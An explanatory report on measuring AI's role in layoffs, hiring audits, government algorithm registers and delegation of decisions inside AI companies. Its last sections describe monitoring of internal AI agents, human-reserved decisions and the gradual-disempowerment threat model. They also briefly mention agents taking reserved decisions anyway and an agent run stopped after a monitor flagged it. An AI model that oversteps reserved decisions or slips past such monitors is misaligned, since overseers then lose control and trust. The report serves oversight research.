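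Employers also have reasons not to tick the box. People who admit to using AI lose others' trust, and an employer may also be creating evidence against itself. In 2025 State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced a bill that would have taxed companies for replacing workers with AI. She later dropped the tax, but a company that ticked the box that year might have been providing evidence that it would owe it.

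Admitting that automation contributed to layoffs could weaken an employer's position in a labour dispute. The nurses' union at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx says that software replaced 12 nurses who had prepared insurance paperwork, in breach of a contract the union had won by striking (Thubron, *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*). The hospital calls the union's claims inaccurate. If it had ticked a box saying that automation contributed, it would have conceded much of the union's case. It probably did not have to file a notice, because layoffs of fewer than 25 people generally fall below the threshold.

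Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, said that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". An employer that leaves the box blank takes little risk, because an official would need the company's internal plans to prove the answer false, and it is unclear what penalty would follow.

### What companies tell investors

Companies are more willing to link job cuts to AI when they address investors. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) gives two examples. Oracle, a software company, reported in a June 2026 filing that its workforce had fallen from 162,000 to 141,000 in a year, and that deploying AI "has resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, told shareholders that AI was the reason for cutting its staff from about 10,000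 to fewer than 6,000. Market Realist's *Over 100 companies including Nike and Amazon submit layoff plans* (2026) reports that Angi, a home-services marketplace, linked about 350 job cuts partly to AI and expected to save $70 million to $80 million a year, or at least $200,000 per job.

These statements cover whole companies, so they don't prove that anyone answered the New York form falsely. But they suggest that the audience affects what companies say. Investors may see job cuts as a sign of lower costs and better technology, while a labour department may see them as a reason for new taxes or rules.

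Companies can instead overstate automation in their statements to investors. A company with falling sales has an incentive to say that AI has made its staff more productive, and outsiders cannot easily check this. AI developers have a similar incentive when they publish figures on how much of their own work AI does.

American authorities have acted against some exaggerated claims about AI. In March 2024 the SEC announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, would pay a combined $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with telling investors that AI completed the app's purchases when workers in the Philippines did so by hand. These cases concerned whether a technology existed or did what the company claimed. A claim that AI contributed to a layoff is much harder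 to disprove.

The New York form and company statements therefore probably err in opposite directions, and neither gives a reliable count of jobs lost to AI.

### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Under the law, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

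The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and racial group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

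#### Who decides whether the law applies?

The law covers only software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the software's output is the only factor in the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides a conclusion that people have reached. A company that ranks applicants by the software's score alone therefore needs an audit, while a company that uses the same software but tells managers to treat the score as one of several equal factors does not, even if the managers nearly always follow the ranking.

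Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, says that Local Law 144 does not apply to employers as long as human managers play the predominant role in the decision. Europe's restriction on "solely" automated decisions leaves a similar gap, but a European court can make a company prove that its reviewers had real authority. Local Law 144 gives applicants no formal way to challenge an employer's judgment about whether the law covers its software.

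Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked compliance with the law five months after it took effect. They had 155 students look through the websites of 391 employers as if applying for jobs. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3 per cent).

The researchers could not tell how many of the employers without a posted audit had broken the law. An employer might not use software the law covers, might not know about the law, or might have decided that its software was exempt. It might also be waiting for an auditor, have posted the audit somewhere hard to find, or have seen the results and chosen not to publish them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

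Employers have a strong reason to keep a bad result private. The researchers put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit could supply the evidence for one. Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits they collected, 96 per cent were above 0.8. This could be because employers hid the worst results or because most of the software is fair.

#### How much do the published audits reveal?

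*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a search, lasting hundreds of hours, for every audit published up to November 2024. It found 116, in 44 reports. Only about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies had published one, although more than 98 per cent use software to track job applicants. The 2 per cent is not a compliance rate, because not all of that software scores people and not all of those companies hire in New York.

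The larger collection contained more unfavourable results, with 53 per cent of its audits showing at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Many of the better ratios were unreliable because 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. For example, suppose the software advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them, the rate for women would be 45 ÷ 150 = 0.3 and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If it advanced all 50 women instead, the ratio would rise to almost 1.3.

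Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the real audits. Under the most pessimistic assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share was 28 per cent.

Some audits reveal almost nothing about the employer that posts them. The law lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same software, or use "test data" when there are too few real applicants. One auditor's test data consisted of random scores for imaginary people. An applicant who found the audit would often learn little about her own chances, and she might struggle to compare it with an earlier one because some employers replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address.

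#### What did the state's auditors find?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies on complaints to enforce the law, but applicants rarely know that software has scored them. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a company blog that summarises the audit, the department received two complaints in those two years. When auditors made 12 test calls to the city's complaint line, staff sent only three to the right place.

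The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective". The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including staff training and more checks that do not depend on complaints.

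Better inspections would fix only part of the problem. Seventeen potential problems at 32 companies suggest that many audits are faulty, but the department also struggled to identify violations by employers that disclosed nothing. To find those, officials would need the power to ask employers, or the companies that sell them the software, which tools they use and how. Wright and colleagues note that the law does not let the department investigate on its own initiative, and conclude that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

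### Newer laws on AI layoffs

Several American legislatures have tried to improve on the New York layoff form, mainly by defining the question more carefully or asking it more often.

| Law or bill | Who reports | What they report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York layoff form | Employers giving notice of mass layoffs | Whether automation contributed | In use since March 2025 |
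| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | Employers giving notice of mass layoffs | Whether the cuts are connected to AI or other new technology | In force since October 2026 |
| California's SB 951 | Employers giving notice of mass layoffs | Jobs, tasks and type of technology, if AI or automation was a substantial cause | Signed; starts in 2027 |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Businesses with more than 50 staff, and all listed companies | Yearly estimates of AI's effect on jobs and hours | Passed; no decision by the governor reported |
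| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Major companies and federal agencies | Layoffs related to AI | Before Congress |

*Schemes for reporting the effect of AI on jobs.*

California's law has the clearest wording. If AI or other automation caused the job losses "in whole or in substantial part", the notice must open with "This notice is for a technology displacement". The state will publish a summary every quarter. The law starts on 1 January 2027 according to National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* (2026), although Giella gives July. It leaves the existing penalties unchanged (Littler, *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, 2026), so the label makes admissions more visible but doesn't make false denials easier to catch. California will also be able to compare the notices with a public tracker it has announced, which will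 use benefit claims to measure AI-related unemployment.

New York's AI Labor Information Act would cover workforce changes that never produce a layoff notice. Companies would have to estimate how many people they had displaced and hired, whose hours had changed and how many posts they had left unfilled because of AI. They would also have to describe the tasks AI performs and how people oversee it. A company that failed to report could pay up to $500 a day. The Department of Labor would publish only combined figures, according to Mondaq's *AI In The Empire State, Two Bills Could Create New Compliance Obligations* (2026). Companies would therefore risk less by reporting honestly, but workers and customers could not use the figures to respond to any particular company.

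Critics doubt that employers can answer accurately. David Kertai, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues that companies would report inconsistent figures because most AI tools make workers more productive rather than replacing them directly. Even an honest employer could report any of several numbers. Suppose a call centre has 100 staff who each handle 50 calls a day. New software lets each handle 62.5, while daily calls fall from 5,000 to 4,500, so the centre needs only 72 people and cuts 28 jobs.

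- Without the software, the fall in calls would have cost 10 jobs, which leaves 18 for AI.
- Without the fall in calls, the software would have cost 20 jobs.
- If the company counts every job lost "in whole or in part" because of AI, as the New York bill requires, the answer could be 28.

Standard forms could settle which method to use, but the company would still have to estimate what would have happened without the software.

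Hochul has until the end of 2026 to sign or veto the bill. On 20 November she vetoed another AI disclosure bill, which would have made AI platforms warn users that answers might be wrong. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports that technology trade groups had lobbied against it. Her main objections were that that bill covered too many kinds of content and might breach free-speech protections, so the veto is weak evidence of how she will treat a report to the Department of Labor.

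US Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. The bill would require companies and agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House version in the summer of 2026. Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

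## What have public registers of government algorithms revealed?

Several governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. These registers are the closest thing yet to a public record of which official decisions are influenced by software. They show how many tools agencies report using, what the tools are for and often who supplied them, but give much less detail on how far officials rely on the results.

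The two best-known failures of automated government, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt, both began before these registers existed. Victims, lawyers, journalists and public inquiries exposed them. A register entry might have helped, but only if officials had written it candidly.

### What the registers contain

The UK has the most detailed form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. First published in November 2021, it has a plain summary for the public and a fuller part for experts, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. Departments must explain how a tool fits into a decision, what staff do with its output, what training they need and how people can appeal. Reporting became compulsory for central departments and their arm's-length bodies in 2025. By April 2026 they had published 125 records, according to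 *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website.

The United States has the longest list. A 2020 executive order required federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines them. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports 3,611 uses for 2025, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818. For "high-impact" uses, agencies should also describe testing, monitoring and appeals. Some entries contain very little detail. *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), from USITC, a small trade agency, gives little more than the task, the product's name and a range for the number of users.

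The Dutch Algorithm Register covers municipalities as well as ministries. It listed 1,000 algorithms in September 2025, up from 675 in January, according to the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). Its form has a field for human intervention.

Since 2019, Canadian federal bodies have had to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they automate a decision. The assessment gives each system an impact level from I to IV, and at the top two levels a human must make the final decision. In November 2025 the government also published an AI register with 409 systems. Its columns cover each system's purpose, users, developer and data, but not human oversight. Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, suggests adding whether a human oversees the system and at what point. In its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, the Treasury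 Board of Canada Secretariat promises a second version by the end of 2026.

| Register | Latest count | Human role | Known gaps | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 125 records (April 2026) | Staff's part in the decision, training, appeals | Tools that departments did not identify | Departments write their own records |
| United States | 3,611 uses (2025) | Whether the output is the "principal basis" for a decision | Defence and some intelligence uses; many risk details | Agencies report, OMB combines |
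| Netherlands | 1,000 algorithms (September 2025) | A field for human intervention | About 95 per cent of AI systems in a 2024 survey | Each body checks its own; state auditors asked to test |
| Canada | 409 systems (November 2025) | No field | Over 150 federal bodies have no entry | Treasury Board compiled it from existing records |

*Four national registers. The counts are not comparable, because each country defines an entry differently.*

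### How much is missing?

The best measurement of a register's coverage comes from the Dutch court of audit, the Algemene Rekenkamer. It argued in 2024 that parliament can steer the government's use of AI only if it knows what the government uses. Seventy public bodies told the auditors about 433 AI systems, and only about 5 per cent, roughly 22, were in the register. Not all 433 belonged there, because the register concentrates on high-risk and influential systems. The register has also grown quickly since then.

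Dutch ministries promised to register all their high-risk systems by the end of 2025. In May 2025 the education ministry (OCW) had five entries and had not finished its inventory. In September the interior ministry decided against a legal duty to register, at least for now. It asked the state's internal audit service to test whether the entries were accurate and complete.

In the UK, *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that the government met its target of publishing a record for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March 2025. The target excluded arm's-length bodies, later purchases and anything a department had overlooked. Even so, the result was a clear improvement on January 2025, when Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records.

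Canada's register has larger gaps. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries and found that only 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies appeared. They could not find Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to process visa applications, although it might be listed under another name. The immigration department has said that Chinook contains no AI, so it may fall outside the register's definition however much it shapes officers' work. A study that Das and colleagues cite found published impact assessments for only 4 per cent of 303 automated tools.

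The American inventories leave out the Defense Department, some intelligence agencies and any AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about managing risks. The growth rate is also uncertain, since OMB's figures show a rise of 105 per cent in a year, while Brookings calculated 69 per cent from a higher total for 2024.

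### Who uses the registers?

The most clearly documented users of the registers are officials, auditors, researchers and specialist journalists. The Dutch interior ministry says that its register, although meant mainly for citizens, increasingly serves governments, supervisors and academics. In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), Congress's audit office, the GAO, used the American lists to show that reported AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 to 1,110 in a year. FedScoop, a news site about federal technology, used them to compare how agencies disclose high-impact uses. Neither Brookings nor Das and colleagues describe anyone who used an entry to challenge a decision about themselves.

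Legislators have mostly responded to gaps in the registers by demanding more disclosure. A 2023 motion in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, stated that the register was not binding and that many algorithms were missing. In the same debate, an MP said the government had still not answered an almost year-old request to list the algorithms that had resulted from its earlier campaign against fraud.

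Registers may do the most good inside government. If a supplier discovers that its software misreads foreign names, officials with a register can find most of the affected systems in an afternoon, instead of asking every department whether it uses the product. Canada's register shows that Microsoft supplied 46 of the 409 systems, which helps when negotiating prices or judging how much the state depends on one company. The Canadian government also hopes the register will keep departments from buying or building the same tool twice.

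The American government tried to support this by linking AI uses to specific contracts and tenders, according to *AI in Action*, a page on the federal chief information officers' website. But Brookings found that most of the 2025 entries gave no details of how the tool was developed. Among the 1,600 or so that did, contractors had worked on about 63 per cent. An inventory can discipline purchasing only if officials must complete it before signing a contract, and none of the evaluations tests whether they do.

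### Do the entries show who decides?

The main criticism of registers is that a list of tools does not show who makes the decisions. About 86 per cent of the systems in Canada's register are for government employees. According to the entries, trained staff usually make the final decision, but Das and colleagues found that the entries seldom explain how staff learn to interpret the output or what they do when it is wrong.

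Their most worrying example is a border agency system called Fuzzy Search, which compares records on travellers and goods and flags possible risks. It draws on 28 collections of personal data, more than any other system in the register. The entry contains almost nothing about how officers use the flags.

A flagging system can make most of the decisions even when people make the final decision on every flag. Suppose software screens 100,000 travellers and flags 1,000, and officers interview those 1,000 and stop 50. A register could truthfully state that officers decide whom to stop, but the software alone chose whom they interviewed and ruled out the other 99,000. A useful entry would give the numbers screened, flagged and stopped.

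The American inventories show that the definition affects which uses agencies flag. Under President Biden, agencies had to flag uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. The Trump administration narrowed this to uses whose output is the "principal basis" for a decision. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years' inventories and found that agencies had downgraded 32 of them, including nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency explained that the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

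Two agencies in the same department interpreted the test differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement classed such uses as not high-impact, while Customs and Border Protection classed similar ones as high-impact and noted that officials did not rely on the output alone. New York City's hiring law has the same weakness, since the organisation using the software judges how important it is, and that judgement determines how much the organisation must disclose.

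Auditors can find more than a register shows because they examine the system itself. In Algemene Rekenkamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the Dutch auditors told parliament that the police had carried out no data protection impact assessment for iTrechter, a system that applies profiles to data from sensors such as number-plate cameras, and had taken no steps against indirect discrimination. For about half of the profiles examined, the police had not explicitly justified why they needed the personal data. A police force is unlikely to disclose any of this in a register entry it writes itself. However, the auditors examine only about three algorithms a year, while the register covers far more systems in much less depth.

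### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From about 2013 the Dutch tax office wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded large repayments. Parents could have to repay the entire benefit over a small mistake. For example, if a family received €10,000 in benefit but could prove only €1,500 of the €2,000 it was supposed to pay towards childcare itself, the tax office could demand the whole €10,000 back.

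A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, noticed the pattern in 2014, when many parents who used the same childminding agency lost their benefits. The national ombudsman criticised the tax office in 2017. From 2018 the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws published documents and parents' accounts, while two MPs, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept questioning ministers. In 2020 the data protection authority reported that software that selected applications for checking had treated not being Dutch as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry followed, and the government resigned in January 2021.

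An honest entry in today's register could have revealed the use of nationality years earlier, because the form has a field for the data a system uses. But the tax office might not have had to publish it. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the government explains that public bodies may leave out algorithms that select people for fraud checks, or hide the risk indicators, so that fraudsters can't adapt to them. Public bodies must be able to justify an omission, but if the tax office had made one, the register would not have shown the families that the system used nationality.

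The entry would also have missed much of the harm, because a register of algorithms does not cover officials' suspicions or how they interpret the law. The case that González Pérez uncovered began with a fraud team's suspicions about one agency, not with the software's scores. The demands for full repayment came from a harsh reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court accepted until 2019.

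### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 Australia's welfare agency used an automated method to claim back benefits from more than 400,000 people, many of whom owed nothing. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the next 13. Her tax record shows A$13,000, which the software divides by 26:

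13,000 ÷ 26 = A$500 a fortnight

The software concludes that she earned A$500 in every fortnight she was on benefits and failed to report it. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, it calculates a debt of:

13 × 0.5 × (500 − 100) = A$2,600

She owes nothing, but she has to find old payslips to prove it.

People who received these demands exposed the scheme by telling journalists about them around the new year of 2017, and volunteers collected hundreds of cases on a website called #NotMyDebt. The averaging method was public knowledge within weeks, and an ombudsman's report and a Senate inquiry followed that year. But the scheme continued for almost three more years. It ended when Victoria Legal Aid took the case of one recipient, Deanna Amato, to the Federal Court and the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt was unlawful. In 2023 a royal commission showed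 that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that the method did not comply with the law.

A good register entry would have helped at the start. Staff no longer checked most of these debts before the agency sent them out, and a field on human review should have shown that. An entry that described the averaging would have let welfare lawyers object before the first letters arrived. But the agency would have written the entry, and it had played down the averaging even when it sought approval for the scheme. The entry would also have left out the legal advice. People already knew how the method worked by early 2017, so for the next three years the critics needed a court ruling rather than more information.

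Some registers might not have listed Robodebt, because dividing annual income by 26 is arithmetic, not AI. The UK's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* defines an algorithmic tool as one that uses "complex algorithms", which leaves it unclear whether Robodebt would qualify. The Dutch register is broader because it is also meant to include influential algorithms that aren't AI.

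Australia now requires agencies to publish a statement about their use of AI instead of an entry for each system. According to ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), many agencies' statements are hard to find or uninformative.

### The EU database

The AI Act will add an EU-wide database. Developers must register high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who receives benefits, before putting them on the market. Public authorities must also register their use of these systems and summarise their assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. The developer's entry includes the instructions for use, which describe the intended human oversight, but neither entry has to include how often officials overrule the system.

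Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control will go into a closed section that only the European Commission and national authorities can read. Systems like Canada's Fuzzy Search and the Dutch iTrechter would probably go there.

Like the other postponed duties for high-risk systems, registration now starts on 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products such as machinery start on 2 August 2028, but this database does not cover most of those products. Authorities also have until August 2030 to make many of the systems they already use comply, so the oldest government software may be the last to appear in the database. Software that used a method like Robodebt's would probably never appear, because the Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

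## How could the delegation of decisions to AI be measured?

Registers list tools, so to show how much it had delegated, an organisation would have to publish figures about the decisions, such as how many the software makes and how often people change the result. None of the laws described so far requires a full set of these figures. Researchers have proposed several ways to collect them, and a few AI developers have begun to publish some of them.

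Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over work for which institutions now need people. They call for measures of human influence that would reveal this early, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. To measure that share, someone would have to define what counts as a decision and determine who made it when a manager approves an AI system's proposal.

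The most detailed proposals concern AI companies, which increasingly use their own models for research and development (R&D). Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, writes in *When AI builds itself* that it is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". Most of the proposed measures would also work in a bank or a benefits office.

### Work, review and decisions

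Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety, divide delegation into three parts in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, can take over the work itself, such as writing code, and the review of other agents' work. They can also take over decision-making, which covers choosing what to research and approving consequential steps such as releasing a model.

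A benefits office could split its process the same way, into calculating what a claimant is owed, checking the calculation, and approving the payment. An office that has automated only the calculation has delegated much less than one that has automated all three steps, though both could truthfully say they use AI to process claims.

Pistillo and colleagues judge that agents at the leading AI companies already do most of the work and a growing part of the review, while people still make the most consequential decisions. Measuring only the share of work done by AI would therefore overstate how many decisions a company has delegated. By November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, but that figure doesn't show who decided what the code should do.

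They propose separate measures for review and for decisions. For review, a company would report how many deliberately planted flaws get past both its automated monitors and its staff, and how long people take to deal with a problem. OpenAI has published these response times for one incident. Its monitor flagged the problem within 15 minutes, a person began looking three minutes later, and the company stopped the agent's run 2.5 hours after that.

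For decisions, a company would report:

- how far AI has automated each type of task
- how much computing power agents can spend on experiments without asking
- which decisions it reserves for people
- how often people reject bad proposals that testers have planted
- any case in which an agent took a reserved decision anyway.

The list of decisions reserved for humans would be the easiest to publish, but companies have not made clear which decisions it would include. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in a share-offering document in November that it was considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but it did not name them.

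### What could a company record now?

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures and assesses how practical each would be. Three of them show most directly who decides.

One method is a short survey that staff would complete whenever they make a high-stakes decision, such as starting an expensive training run or releasing a model. They would tick whether AI drew up the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the paperwork or made a recommendation that they adopted with little change. They would then rate how crucial the AI was and describe how they oversaw it. A company could add the survey to the form that managers already sign. However, managers may not want to admit how much the AI contributed.

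Software could also record how researchers spend their time. If they move from designing experiments to instructing AI and checking its output, the company has probably delegated more. Time is only a rough measure of delegation, because a tired reviewer can spend an hour on a document without understanding it. Staff may also object to software that monitors their screens.

The third measure is a list of what AI systems may do without permission, such as changing live code or starting a training run. Companies have to set these permissions anyway, so writing them down takes little extra work. But practice may differ from the listed policy. Chan and colleagues warn that a company may grant exceptions easily, and that human approval "could be perfunctory".

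Other measures come from company accounts. Suppose a company spends 60 per cent of its research budget on computing and most of the rest on staff. If the computing share rises to 80 per cent, AI may be replacing researchers, but the company may also be paying more for chips or training a larger model. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measures together. For example, a company should worry if AI is playing a larger part in high-stakes decisions while AI-generated work contains more defects.

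### Automation levels

Surveys and permission lists produce descriptions, which are hard to compare between companies. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, offers a common scale. O\*NET is the American database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks. Its entry for computer scientists is too vague to show what AI has automated, so Epoch AI listed more than 60 tasks that staff at leading AI companies perform and rated each from 0 to 5. Anthropic has adopted the scale and calls the levels AL0 to AL5.

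| Level | Name | What the AI does | Example from a benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | Nothing | An official decides from the file alone |
| AL1 | Marginal | Helps occasionally, for example with looking things up | An official asks it to find a rule |
| AL2 | Assists | Speeds up parts of the task; a person does most of it and reviews everything | It copies income from payslips and an official checks it |
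| AL3 | Collaborates | Does large parts under close direction; a person still makes the judgements | It drafts the assessment and an official settles each doubtful point |
| AL4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | It assesses the claim and proposes a decision, which an official approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | It decides the claim and pays |

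*The automation scale from Epoch AI, with invented examples.*

On this scale, AL4 differs from AL5 mainly in that a person supervises and approves the result. An office whose officials approve everything without reading it would therefore disclose AL4, although its software was in effect working at AL5.

The share of tasks at each level also depends on how finely someone divides the work. If AI leads one task out of four, the share is 25 per cent. If the company splits that task into three, AI leads three out of six, or 50 per cent, even though the work is the same. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and has asked researchers to correct them.

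### What do developers publish?

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company also rated more than 90 per cent of the work at "collaborates" or above, and none at full autonomy.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. So Anthropic's own models rated how much Anthropic relies on them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude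 now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

Small errors by the model that assigns the levels could change the result noticeably, because well over half of the work sits at "collaborates", one level below "leads". Suppose AI really led 20 per cent of the work and collaborated on 70 per cent. If the model rated one in ten of the collaborative tasks too high, and one in twenty of the AI-led tasks too low, the published share would be:

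20 − 1 + 7 = 26 per cent

An error like this would distort the estimated share more than its trend, since the share would still have risen from under 1 per cent to about 20 per cent. The trend would become unreliable if Anthropic switched to a model that assigned the levels by a looser standard.

Pistillo and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that companies are increasingly handing high-level decisions to AI. The figure is weak evidence of this, because a person still supervises and approves any task that AI "leads".

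A single percentage can also hide where the delegation is. Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. If the 26 are spread evenly, people lead most tasks in every line. If 20 of them make up two whole lines, AI leads every task in those lines, and an early mistake could reach the end without anyone examining it closely. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to publish levels for each type of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads everything.

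Anthropic has also published figures on review. About 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Software checks every action before it happens, and a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, one or two in every thousand. About 50 of those reach a person. The flagging rate implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week:

50 reviewed ÷ 50 to 100 million ≈ one in every one to two million

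This is the clearest published figure for delegated review, though it covers only safety checks. Staff who supervise agents also see some of the agents' work while doing their jobs.

OpenAI instead reports that its research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, and how often agents succeed at each type of task. It does not report automation levels. Figures based on volume soon lose their meaning. When OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow, they ran for 88 hours and generated text that Pistillo and colleagues estimate would take one person thousands of years to read. Measured by volume, the project was almost entirely delegated, regardless of whether people or agents chose the problem and the approach.

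Developers can also measure how their customers delegate. In a September 2025 report, Anthropic classified 77 per cent of business use through its programming interface as automation, where the user hands over the task. On its chat website the figure was about 50 per cent. A later edition found that just over half of the website's conversations were collaborative. Most use of the programming interface was still automation, which Anthropic attributes to programs sending the requests. These figures cover one supplier, and Anthropic counts a request to reformat a spreadsheet the same as a request to rank job applicants.

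Outsiders can check little of this. Chan and colleagues point out that companies could understate automation for fear that governments will intervene. Companies could also overstate it to investors. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees'. But Pistillo and colleagues report that in the most extensive independent assessment so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and a planned check on the computing power devoted to safety was dropped part-way through.

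### One agency, several percentages

Even an honest organisation with perfect records could report very different figures for how much it delegates to AI. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year. Software decides 90,000 small ones automatically, worth €200 each on average. Officials decide the other 10,000, worth €9,000 each on average, after seeing the software's recommendation, and they follow it in 9,800 cases.

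The small claims add up to €18 million and the large ones to €90 million.

| What counts as delegated | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic decisions, by number | 90,000 ÷ 100,000 | 90 per cent |
| Automatic decisions, by money | €18 million ÷ €108 million | 17 per cent |
| Automatic decisions and followed advice, by number | 99,800 ÷ 100,000 | 99.8 per cent |
| Automatic decisions and followed advice, by money | €106.2 million ÷ €108 million | 98 per cent |

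*Invented figures. The last row assumes that the 200 claims in which officials rejected the advice were of average size.*

All four percentages are accurate. A minister facing criticism would quote 17 per cent, while a supplier trying to sell the software elsewhere would quote 90 per cent. If a mandate let agencies choose the measure, each would report whichever figure suited it that year, and nobody could compare one agency with another.

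Weighting decisions by money isn't always better than counting them. A €200 payment may buy a family's food for a week, while a €9,000 grant may make little difference to a prosperous business. If the agency weighted claims by the amount it paid out, refused claims would count as zero, although a wrong refusal can do the most harm. A useful report would give the number of claims in each size band, how many the software decided alone, and how many of those it refused.

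The agency could also improve its figures without changing its conduct. If one official approved the 90,000 small claims in batches of 1,000, the share that software decided alone would fall from 90 per cent to zero. Counting decisions that follow the software's advice as delegated would prevent this, because the figure would stay at 99.8 per cent. But that figure would be the same whether the official studied every file and agreed with the software or never opened a file.

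### Telling agreement from rubber-stamping

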